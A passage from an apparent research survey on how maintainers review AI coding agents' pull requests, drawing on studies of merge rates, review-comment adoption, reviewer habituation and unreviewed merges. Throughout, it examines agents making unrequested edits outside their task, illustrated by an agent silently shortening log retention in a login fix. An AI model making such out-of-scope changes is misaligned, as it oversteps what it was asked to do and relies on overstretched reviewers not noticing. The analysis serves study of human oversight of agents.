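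Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues inspected, maintainers had rejected three for being too large and 59 without explanation. *VeeReview* (2026) summarises a study by Abujadallah and colleagues of 306 unmerged fixes by agents, in which inactivity was the most common of 14 reasons for not merging, at 17.3%. None of these sources counts unrelated edits separately. Maintainers may object to such edits more often than the recorded reasons show, because many close a pull request without explanation and others may have an edit removed and then merge the rest.

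Rejection is also a poor measure of whether the agent made a mistake. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found clear failures by the agent, such as failing tests, in only 35.7%. In 31.2%, the cause was procedural, such as a duplicate or a pull request opened only as a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

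Merging has similar weaknesses as a measure of approval. Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged pull requests. In 7.7%, the agent revised its code after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added commits before the merge. They saw neither in 79.1%, and the remaining 5.5% were unclear.

That 79.1% would include a pull request merged unchanged after a scope warning, because feedback counted only if the agent then revised the code. It would also include a pull request that a reviewer had read closely and found faultless, or one that a maintainer had merged at a glance. Many agent pull requests have no recorded human review. This category is the closest these records come to showing what happens after scope warnings, but Peralta and colleagues did not count the warnings within it.

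Projects also often merge human-written pull requests without revision. Watanabe and colleagues found that 54.9% of merged Claude Code pull requests contained only the initial commit, compared with 58.5% of the same developers' other merged pull requests. A merge is good evidence that the project accepted the change as a whole, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed with each edit.

Huang and colleagues looked for disapproval in the tone of reviewers' comments, but first measured how much new code repeated a project's existing code. They used 617 pull requests from crewAI, a Python project. A model converted each function into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared every new function with every existing one. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity found, so a single near-copy was enough to raise it. Scores averaged 0.29 for agents' pull requests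 and 0.15 for people's.

Huang and colleagues then analysed comments on 3,858 pull requests from a wider group of Python projects. Reviewers' comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted. The researchers suggest that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant.

Their evidence for this is weak. They did not check whether reviewers had commented on the repetitive functions in particular, and a polite comment can still contain an objection. Duplicating code is also different from making edits outside the task. If an agent fixes the login timeout with a new helper function that duplicates an old one, the fix still needs a helper, and the right objection is that the agent should have used the existing one.

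### What happens after the merge

Later repairs can reveal faults that a reviewer missed or decided to tolerate. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests for 30 days, looking for bug fixes that changed at least one of the same files. An AI model judged whether each fix repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced. One of the researchers checked a sample of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that the model was right about 90% of them.

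Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible follow-up fix and 4.5% had a confirmed one. To compare agents with people fairly, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used only the months that both groups covered. Confirmed fixes followed 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the difference could be quite small. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes.

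The amount of review did not consistently predict which merged agent pull requests would later need a fix. Across all projects, those that needed one had received slightly less review activity, including comments. But within a single project, those with more review activity were more likely to need a fix, perhaps because difficult changes attract more discussion and go wrong more often.

These follow-up fixes cover faults of every kind, including those in the code the developer requested. They leave out problems that take longer to appear. In the login example, the team discovers the missing logs a month after the merge, which could be too late for the fix to be counted.

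Other research is more favourable to agents' code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones from Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. According to a summary by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Rahman and Shihab found that developers modified agents' code less often than human code after the merge, although the modifications were more often corrections. A low modification rate is ambiguous evidence about unrequested edits, since an unneeded setting may remain for years simply because nobody uses it.

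Reverts would be a clearer sign that maintainers regretted a merge, but the available counts don't show how often people undo an agent's merged change. By one count, 2.66% of agent pull requests contain a reverting commit, though that commit may only undo something the agent tried earlier in the same pull request. The breakdown by task from Ehsani and colleagues lists only 16 pull requests, of the 33,596, whose main purpose is to revert earlier work. If a developer restored the 30-day log default by hand, the repository might not record it as a revert.

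### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Some maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-quality contributions that appear to be AI-generated. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. After false matches were removed, 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories remained, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. Two projects accounted for about 42% of these pull requests. The label depends on the maintainer's judgement, and only 13.9% of the pull requests had an upfront disclosure of AI use.

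Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 slop pull requests (0.6%) and closed half of the rest within about six and a half hours. Size doesn't explain these rejections, because the median slop pull request changed only 37 lines in two files.

The sharp contrast with AIDev's 71.5% merge rate doesn't show that a maintainer's warning leads to rejection, because maintainers may add the label to a pull request they have already decided to close. The label also applies to the whole contribution, while a scope warning may concern one line of an otherwise useful fix.

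Raskin and colleagues also recorded maintainers' reasons, and a pull request could have several. In 49 cases, maintainers said the changes were inconsistent with each other or with the description, which is probably the category closest to an out-of-scope edit. They called the size inappropriate in 37 cases, sometimes because the change was too small. They saw no value in the changes in 92 cases, including one that altered the code's formatting. In 439 cases, they gave no reason.

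In 12 cases, the maintainers pointed to another pull request that had replaced the labelled one and included some or all of its changes. The records therefore show a rejection even though the project kept at least some of the code. In the login example, a maintainer could likewise copy the 40 needed lines into a new pull request and close the agent's. This takes more work than closing a pull request with nothing useful in it, and users would still be logged out too early until the new version was ready.

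## Repository records: what becomes of review comments

Merge rates describe whole pull requests, so they don't show whether developers acted on a particular scope warning. Several research teams have followed individual review comments to see whether the code changed afterwards. None counted scope warnings separately, so their figures cover review comments of every kind.

### How often a comment leads to a change

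In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 automated reviewers, chosen in January 2025, that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating work in a repository. They compared 4,486 comments from the four most popular tools, all running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 models, with 1,166 comments that people wrote in the same 51 repositories during the same periods. Every comment in the comparison was in English, opened its thread and belonged to a pull request that maintainers later merged.

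One AI model judged whether each comment made a specific, actionable point. A second model judged whether later changes to the file addressed at least one such point before the merge. Their combined result on whether a point was addressed matched human labels for 91.5% of 150 test comments.

By this measure, 60.0% of people's comments led to a change. The rates for the tools were 19.2% for CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer, 6.5% for ai-codereviewer, 4.2% for ChatGPT-CodeReview and 0.9% for code-review-gpt. In their discussion, Sun and colleagues describe these as percentages of valid comments, but in their results they calculate them from all comments, including praise and vague advice. Among comments that made a specific point and had a clear outcome, the rates work out to about 79% for people and 9.2% for the four tools together.

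In this study, a comment counts as "valid" if it is specific and actionable, even if it is mistaken. A developer who rightly ignores a valid but mistaken comment lowers the tool's rate.

A larger and more recent study found a similar gap. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 inline conversations, which are discussions attached to particular lines of a diff, from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. The automated reviewers included CodeRabbit, Copilot and Gemini Code Assist. The researchers measured adoption only for code suggestions, where the reviewer writes replacement code that the author can apply. A suggestion counted as adopted if a later commit changed the same line, brought it closer to the suggested code than to the original, and survived into the merged version.

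Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions made by people and 16.6% of the 88,011 made by automated reviewers. The gap was similar for suggestions about defects (53.7% and 16.7%) and for general improvements to the code (59.2% and 16.8%). If maintainers closed a pull request without merging it, every suggestion on it counted as not adopted, regardless of its quality.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python repositories. Automated reviewers look far more successful in this study, but its measure is much looser, since a comment counted as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. The paper describes its date range inconsistently, so the period is unclear.

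| Study | What counted as success | People | Automated reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, all comments | Later changes dealt with at least one point | 60.0% | 0.9% to 19.2%, by tool |
| Sun and colleagues, specific comments with a clear outcome | The same | about 79% | 9.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues, code suggestions | Merged code moved towards the suggestion | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Cynthia and colleagues, comment threads | Someone marked the thread as resolved | not measured | 54.8% (Codex) to 72.9% (Copilot) |

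The first three rows are better evidence of what happened to the code, but they mostly describe review of human-written code. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, automated reviewers started 155,397 conversations. Only 928 of these concerned code by an agent, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. The tools Sun and colleagues studied also ran on models that are now old. Within ChatGPT-CodeReview, developers acted on 5.5% of specific comments from GPT-3.5 models and 16.4% of those from GPT-4 models, so current tools may well do better.

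People started 6,519 conversations about agents' code. In 17.5% of them, a related code change followed the reviewer's first turn without further discussion, compared with 47.6% when people reviewed human-written code. These rates exclude changes made after further discussion, and two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued beyond the reviewer's first turn.

A higher adoption rate isn't always better. Adopted suggestions from automated reviewers added an average of 0.24 lines of code per file, compared with 0.09 for suggestions from people. Those amounts are tiny, but a single comment can do more damage. In *Adversarial Review*, a speculative question led to a failed patch.

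Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, tried to connect the quality of review comments on agent pull requests from AIDev with whether the pull requests were merged. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, and 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had. The researchers then measured comment quality in 98 of the 281 that were closed without merging, using the share of comments that contained keywords about serious matters such as crashes, security or maintainability. That share was 30% or lower in 59 of the 98.

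They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they did not score the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also have neglected pull requests that no person had commented on. The keywords work especially poorly for comments about scope. For example, "This line does not belong in a login fix" mentions no crash or security flaw, so it would probably count as noise.

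### Comments on a line and comments on the whole change

Developers acted more often on comments that pointed to a particular place in the diff. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, developers acted on 19.2% and 6.5% of the comments from the two tools that attach comments to a hunk, one continuous block of changed lines. For the two tools that comment on a whole file at a time, the rates were 4.2% and 0.9%. Other tools posted one general comment on the entire pull request. The researchers read 30 of those and found that developers had acted on one, and only in part.

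Placement may not be the main cause. CodeRabbit's tool, the most successful of the four, also used a prompt of more than 400 words and received the pull request's title and description. ChatGPT-CodeReview used a short, generic prompt and received only the diff.

Including replacement code in a comment also seems to help. Developers acted on 4.2% of specific automated comments that contained no code and 23.2% of those that were mostly code. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person resolved its thread or said they had dealt with it. By that standard, 75.5% of comments with a code suggestion were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without. But a statistical model that combined the features of a comment predicted usefulness only slightly better than chance, so usefulness depends mostly on other factors.

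In the login example, a reviewer can attach a warning to the log-file line and suggest the old value of 30 days, which the author can restore with a click. The 120 reformatted lines are harder to handle this way. A reviewer would more naturally leave one general comment asking to move the formatting to another pull request, and someone would then have to separate the edits.

An objection to scope made in a general comment would also be missing from most of the evidence. Zhong and colleagues and Cynthia and colleagues studied only inline comments, while Sun and colleagues left tools that comment on the whole pull request out of their main comparison. If reviewers often object to scope in general comments, the available adoption rates provide little evidence about those objections.

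### Why developers leave suggestions out

To learn why developers did not adopt automated suggestions, Zhong and colleagues studied a random sample of 383 that developers had replied to but not adopted. An AI model proposed a reason for each, and a researcher checked and finalised the labels.

| Reason | Share of the 383 |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would break the code | 28.7% |
| Someone made a different fix | 24.0% |
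| The suggestion was unnecessary, or the code already handled the problem | 16.4% |
| Someone said they had fixed the problem, but no matching commit was found | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another implementation or style | 10.2% |
| The developer put it off | about 8.5% |
| The answer was unclear | 1.0% |

Almost a quarter of these suggestions led to a different fix from the one the reviewer had proposed. An adoption rate based on matching code therefore understates the influence of comments. For example, a reviewer may warn that a new log-retention setting is out of scope and suggest a period of 30 days. If the developer deletes the setting, the warning has worked even though the suggested line never appears in the code.

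The reasons come only from conversations in which somebody replied, and most automated comments get no reply. About 85% of the conversations that automated reviewers started ended with the reviewer's first comment. Sun and colleagues found only 50 replies to the roughly 4,200 automated comments that had not led to a change. In 64% of those replies, the developer defended the existing code. Developers who didn't reply may have considered the comment and dismissed it, or never opened it.

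Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in threads that nobody had marked as resolved. The developer said the code was intentional in 112 of them and said the comment was wrong in 67. Smaller groups included 25 in which the developer postponed the work, 19 in which they accepted a known drawback, and 11 in which they dismissed the comment as worthless.

Many of the 112 cases depended on knowledge that was missing from the diff. One automated reviewer proposed a different way of recording log messages, and the developer explained that the messages were meant to go to Docker, the software in which the program ran. Another reported that an alert stayed on the screen too long. The developer answered, "Desired behaviour, only shouldn't exist on next load."

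People seem to have an advantage when a comment depends on knowledge of the project or its conventions. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, developers adopted 75.8% of the suggestions in which a person explained such knowledge. Automated reviewers made too few of these suggestions to compare.

Judging scope depends even more on missing context, because the diff doesn't show what the developer asked for. ChatGPT-CodeReview wrote 2,831 of the 4,486 automated comments that Sun and colleagues followed, and it received only the diff. Any scope warning it gave would be a guess, which a developer who knew the task might reasonably reject without much thought.

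The coded reasons resemble the possible explanations for an ignored scope warning, but their proportions can't be assumed to hold for scope warnings. Developers may be quicker to put off a warning about formatting than one about a crash, and an automated reviewer with access to the task may be wrong about scope less often than about design.

### Core and peripheral developers

Developers who know a project well are more likely to reject automated advice on the grounds that the code is intentional. Cynthia and colleagues grouped pull request authors by how many pull requests they had written or reviewed in each repository, calling the most active 20% core developers and the rest peripheral. Their sample contained 284 discussions with core developers and 186 with peripheral ones. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

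| Response in an unresolved thread | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| The code is intentional | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| The comment is wrong | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| Accepted or already acted on | 19.0% | 32.3% |

The paper gives more prominence to a figure of 72%, which is the share of the 112 "intentional" cases that came from core developers, not the share of comments that core developers reject for this reason. The paper also finds that core developers closed 78.1% of the resolved Copilot threads. Both figures may be high simply because core developers received more of the comments.

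Sun and colleagues found a similar difference when they measured code changes. Specific automated comments led to a change 16.1% of the time when the author had made no more than 30 earlier commits to the project, and 3.3% of the time when the author had made more than about 1,000. Experienced authors may have more good reasons to refuse, or they may pay less attention because they trust their own work, but the records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

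An experienced author's refusal to act on a scope warning is useful evidence only if the author knew the task. A core developer may know exactly why the project keeps logs for 30 days but not know that an agent has changed the setting.

### When a resolved thread leaves the problem in place

A thread's status doesn't always show whether the developer dealt with the comment. In 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer accepted the comment or said they had already dealt with it, but nobody had closed the thread. GitHub also lets people close a thread without changing any code. For 11.2% of sampled suggestions, someone claimed a fix but no commit matched it. This suggests that people sometimes believe or report that they have made a repair when they haven't, although some of those fixes may have been in another pull request.

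Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, explains how even an honest decision to close a thread can be wrong. In his example, a function reads a quantity and should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer points out that it accepts -3, and four revisions follow.

1. Someone reformats the line. GitHub marks the comment as outdated because its line has changed, but the function still accepts -3.
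2. Someone adds a check that rejects negative numbers. The reviewer's example now behaves correctly, but the function still accepts zero.
3. Someone moves the check into a helper function and corrects it. The problem is gone.
4. A later edit to the helper lets zero through again.

The first revision changes a line without fixing the fault, so a reviewer who closes the thread at that point closes it too early. A reviewer who tests only -3 will close it after the second revision, although the fault is not fully fixed. The third revision fixes it, but the fourth brings it back, and a thread closed after the third will still be marked "resolved".

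Alenezi built small Python programs with known faults and revised them in ways like these. One rule treated a comment as resolved once the lines it was originally attached to had changed. In 460 of the 631 assessments where the fault was still present, this rule marked the comment as resolved. Rerunning three tests whenever the code they depended on had changed reduced such errors to 11%. These figures depend on the revisions Alenezi chose to build, so they are not estimates of how often developers wrongly close threads on GitHub.

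Something similar could happen to the log-file line. The agent might respond to a scope warning by moving the number 7 out of a function and into a named setting at the top of the file. The flagged line has changed and the comment is outdated, but the application still deletes its logs after a week.

The repair is easy to check in this case because the task gave no reason to change log retention, so log retention should work the same in the merged version as it did on the main branch before. A reviewer can compare the two versions without thinking of every input that might fail. Scope warnings are also good to measure for this reason, since researchers could often tell from the final diff whether the unrelated edit was still there.

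### When it is reasonable to ignore the comments

Suppose an automated reviewer leaves 20 comments on the login pull request. Four are correct and worth acting on, including the warning about the log-file line. The maintainer needs two minutes to check each comment. These numbers are invented.

Checking everything takes 40 minutes, or 10 minutes for each valid finding. If the scope warning is the only one the maintainer cares about, finding it takes the full 40 minutes. Skipping the batch saves that time but loses all four findings.

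Whether skipping this batch is a good decision depends on how much time the four faults would take up later. Suppose three are small and would each take five minutes to fix, while the fourth, the missing logs, would take up five hours of the team's time during a security investigation. Skipping the batch then saves 40 minutes now but uses 315 later, which is plainly a bad decision.

But the maintainer has to choose before reading. Suppose every batch contains three small faults, and one batch in 20 also contains a warning as serious as the log-file one. A maintainer who skips every batch then loses an average of 30 minutes per batch, 15 to the small faults and 15 to the serious warnings. Checking everything in a batch takes 40 minutes, so skipping saves time. If one batch in 10 contains a serious warning, the average loss from skipping rises to 45 minutes and checking becomes worthwhile.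 The two choices take the same time when the rate is one batch in 12.

A maintainer can therefore follow a sensible habit and still merge the log-file line. The calculation leaves out the time needed for repairs. It also assumes that the maintainer knows how often serious warnings occur, which someone who never reads the comments cannot find out.

More accurate comments change the result considerably. At the 75% GitHub gives for its most accurate Copilot setting, 15 of 20 comments would be valid, and the review time would be less than three minutes per valid comment. It also helps if the maintainer can consider comments separately. If they could spot the scope warning from its opening words after a minute of skimming, finding and checking it would take three minutes in all.

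There is some evidence that developers act on review comments more often when they have asked for them. Sun and colleagues found that 12.8% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific comments led to a change when a developer had to trigger the review, compared with 6.8% when it ran automatically. They suggest that too many automatic comments make developers less willing to respond, which fits developers' complaints about noisy bots. However, a developer who requests a review probably already wants advice, and only 86 comments came from requested reviews.

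### The missing count of scope warnings

We found no study that reports an adoption rate for scope warnings or counts how often maintainers merge a pull request unchanged after one. One reason is how researchers sort comments. Zhong and colleagues used nine types of feedback, including defects, tests and questions about the code, while Cynthia and colleagues used 15 categories, ranging from faulty logic to naming. Neither scheme has a category for edits that don't belong in the pull request. A scope warning could end up under design discussion, code organisation or general improvement, where readers can't separate it from the other comments.

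These records include scope warnings. Zhong and colleagues reproduce part of a conversation from the agoric-sdk project, in which a reviewer asked a coding agent, "Can you split the ymax-planner changes into a separate PR?" The agent replied that it would undo those changes and open a new pull request for them. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent said it could not create pull requests directly. The conversation lasted 16 turns, and the published extract does not show what the project eventually merged.

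In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing code outside the change, and found them in 6.5%. In one, the reviewer recommended a function that the project already had. The 6.5% is not a rate of scope warnings, because reviewers who name outside code are often asking the agent to look at more of the project, whereas reviewers who warn about scope are asking it to change less.

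Some unrelated edits never receive a warning. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed an instruction file, which sets out how coding agents should work in a project. In 58.2% of them, no reviewer commented on the instruction change. These include 949 pull requests in which reviewers commented on the code but not the instructions. Some of the instruction changes may have been part of the task, but the result shows how easily a secondary change can get through review even when reviewers comment on the code.

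General adoption rates don't show how often maintainers merge flagged edits. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, developers did not adopt 83.4% of automated code suggestions, but that figure includes incorrect suggestions, suggestions on pull requests that were never merged, and suggestions about problems that someone fixed another way.

To count directly how often flagged unrelated edits are merged, researchers would have to start with comments that object to an edit's scope, including general comments on the whole pull request. They would then compare the flagged lines at the time of the warning with the merged version, and check whether the edit was still there in another form. They would also need the original task to judge whether the warning was right, and repository records often lack it.

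The count would also need to treat each flagged edit separately. If the maintainer has the log-file line restored but merges the 120 reformatted lines, the pull request has changed since the warning, but it still contains one of the two edits the reviewer objected to.

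## Reviewers and teams followed over time: what happens to scrutiny as volume grows

How a maintainer treats a scope warning may depend on how many agent pull requests they have already reviewed and how many more are waiting. Researchers have followed the same reviewers, projects or company for months to see whether people review less closely as the number of agents' changes grows. None of these studies examines unrelated edits or warnings about them separately, but they are evidence of how likely a person is to notice such an edit or read such a warning.

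### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested for habituation, a fall in a reviewer's scrutiny as the same kind of change recurs. The study covered the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The median reviewer submitted 17 reviews, and 52 reviewers submitted 50 or more.

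The researchers put each reviewer's reviews in date order and split them at the midpoint. Approvals made up 30.1% of reviews in the early halves and 36.8% in the late halves. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

They then numbered each person's reviews in chronological order and sorted all the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, by position. Position appears to be relative to each reviewer's own total, so someone with 50 reviews would contribute their first five to the first decile and their last five to the tenth. The approval rate rose 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first decile to 42.4% in the tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Because the 14.5-point rise compares only the first and last deciles, it overstates how much a typical reviewer changed between the first half of their reviews and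 the second.

These approval rates are shares of reviews, and one pull request can receive several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice on the login fix and then approves it, the approval rate for that pull request is one in three. If the agent's next fix needs only one round of comments, the rate is one in two, although the reviewer approved both fixes. A rising rate may therefore mean that reviewers asked for fewer rounds of changes, even if they approved nothing they would have refused before.

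Reviewers also commented less. The average number of inline comments per review fell 22%, from 1.01 in the first decile to 0.79 in the tenth. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late ones. Most of that time could be waiting, so the increase doesn't show that anyone read more slowly or carefully. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each change, but they had no data on reading time.

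Their main evidence for reduced inspection is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those with a stable rate left about as many. However, an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so some link between approval rates and comment counts would appear even if everyone read as closely as ever.

### The comments that reviewers still wrote

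A reviewer who has stopped paying attention might also write vaguer or more repetitive comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for this in 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often a comment named specific code such as a file or function, and whether it asked a question or proposed an action.

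None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. The result was the same for longer comments alone and for mid-length comments alone. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the tenth. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but their comments stayed about as long and as specific as before, which is some evidence that weariness alone doesn't explain the drop.

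The follow-up also shows how small the change in approvals was. The average reviewer's approval rate rose by 6.1 points, but reviewers differed so much that this was only a quarter of the standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.25), conventionally a small effect.

One method did detect a change in the comments. The researchers compared comments by meaning, much as Huang and colleagues compared functions, and measured the distance between a person's average early comment and average late comment. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each person's comments at random. Different reviewers' comments changed in different ways, so there was no common drift towards carelessness. A change of subject could also explain the difference, since someone who reviews login code in March and logging code in June will write different comments with equal care.

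This signal's practical value is doubtful. A classifier based on these distances, used to detect whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a person's sequence, scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Always guessing "later" scores 0.71. Approval also tended to change before the specificity of comments did, with little sign of the reverse, so a team that waits for comments to become vaguer would probably be warned too late.

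### Tired reviewers, earned trust or better agents

Reviewers may have approved more because they were tiring, because they had learned which agents deserved trust, or because the agents had improved.

If better agents were the cause, approvals should track the date more closely than the reviewer's experience. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, using both date and experience to predict approval. On average, experience predicted approval and the date added little. But a reviewer's experience, measured by review count, rises with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

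The control for size has a similar weakness. The median agent pull request did not shrink from month to month, so smaller changes alone do not explain the approvals. But the agents' code may have improved, since Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor all received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

Reviewers seem to have become more comfortable with agents in general, rather than learned which ones to trust. Approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but only the Copilot change is clearly different from zero. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, the rises for Copilot, Codex and Devin were nearly equal, at 8.7 to 9.8 points. If reviewers had learned which agents to trust, approval should have risen for some and not for others. However, very few people had reviewed two agents often enough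 for a direct comparison.

The control for human pull requests bears most directly on tiredness, because an exhausted reviewer would presumably wave people's code through as well. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents and 37.8% for people. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1% and the agents' rate was about ten points above it. (The follow-up paper describes the human rate as having no clear direction, but neither paper reports a rise.)

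So reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. They may have become habituated to agents' changes in particular, but the comparison with human-written code cannot distinguish this from justified trust or better agents. The comparison also uses monthly averages instead of following individual reviewers, because too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds of code in both periods.

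Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. The change is also small, which matters as much as its cause. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many faults the same people let through early and late, and AIDev doesn't record this.

### Whether anyone reviews the change

*Habituation at the Gate* covers only reviews that took place. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked how often merged pull requests were reviewed at all. Most of this Carnegie Mellon University paper develops a theory from practitioners' writing, but it begins by analyzing the histories, up to February 2026, of 2,860 public repositories that contained both agent and human pull requests.

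In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. On this measure, oversight of agents' code improved.

The improvement came from a minority of projects. In the median project, nearly every merged agent pull request had some human review in every month of the study. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Some projects may have started reviewing them, and projects that adopted agents later may have been more careful from the start.

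Projects that skip review seem to do so selectively. In these projects, no human reviewed 69% of agents' test changes, compared with 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. An unrelated edit would therefore be more likely to go unseen in a refactoring than in a bug fix.

Repositories tend to merge either all of agents' pull requests automatically or none of them. Automatically merged changes are generally smaller and more focused, which leaves less room for unrelated edits, though they could still include a one-line change to a log-file default.

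### When the only reviewer is the person who asked for the change

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The percentages below are each project's rate over the whole period, averaged across projects. They include the early months and count small projects as much as large ones, so the share of unreviewed pull requests is higher than in the combined figures for early 2026.

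| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on who counts as the author. For agent pull requests, "the author" here means the developer who invoked the agent. Adding the last two rows then shows that someone else took part in 25.4% of agent pull requests, about half the human figure of 48.0%. But the developer did not write the code, so it is also reasonable to call the agent the author and the developer an independent reviewer. The agent figure then rises to 65.5%, well above the human one.

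The developer who set the task is well placed to spot an unrelated edit, but they also want the fix merged and may have read only the agent's summary. The "only the author" group appears to include threads where the developer just left a comment, so a thread's inclusion doesn't prove that the developer read the diff. GitHub's rule against counting the developer's own approval follows the stricter definition.

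The choice of definition partly explains why other studies sound much more alarming. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests produced by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone except their creator. That is close to the 74.6% in the first two rows of the table. The creators may have reviewed these changes themselves, so the figure does not show how many changes nobody looked at.

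*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same person submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests and 57.63% of merged human ones. Someone else may have reviewed the change before it was merged, so these rates can be high even in a project that reviews everything.

Timing matters too, since a snapshot from mid-2025 would look much worse than one from early 2026.

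### How coverage can rise while depth falls

Agarwal and colleagues present their trend as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported. The two results can both be true, because one concerns how many pull requests receive a review and the other concerns what reviewers do during a review.

Suppose a project merges 100 agent pull requests a month. At first, reviewers look at 50 of them and leave two comments on each. A year later, they look at 86 and leave one comment on each. Review coverage has risen, but the total number of comments has fallen from 100 to 86. These numbers are invented, but researchers have found a milder version of this pattern in real projects.

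*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares open-source AI projects from 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the share with a formal review by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%, but human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their earlier level. For pull requests with detected AI use, comments fell to 36% of that level.

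Forty-two accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests received far less attention. Fewer than 30% of their pull requests had a human review, and only 3% to 7% had any inline comments.

Reviewers may have done more work overall even as comments per line fell. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in 2026 than in early 2024. If the total amount of code grew by a similar factor, 46% as many comments per line would still mean about 30% more comments overall. Comments per line may also have fallen because automated reviewers dealt with some problems before a person looked at the code. Either way, a maintainer who gives each pull request the same amount of attention is more likely to miss one changed default when the diff is much longer.

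### A company that doubled its pull requests

The clearest record of growing review load comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

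| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

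The first row shows a rise to 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of it to AI, with a cautious estimate of 1.46 times for an individual developer. The full increase matters to reviewers because they have to deal with every pull request, whatever caused it.

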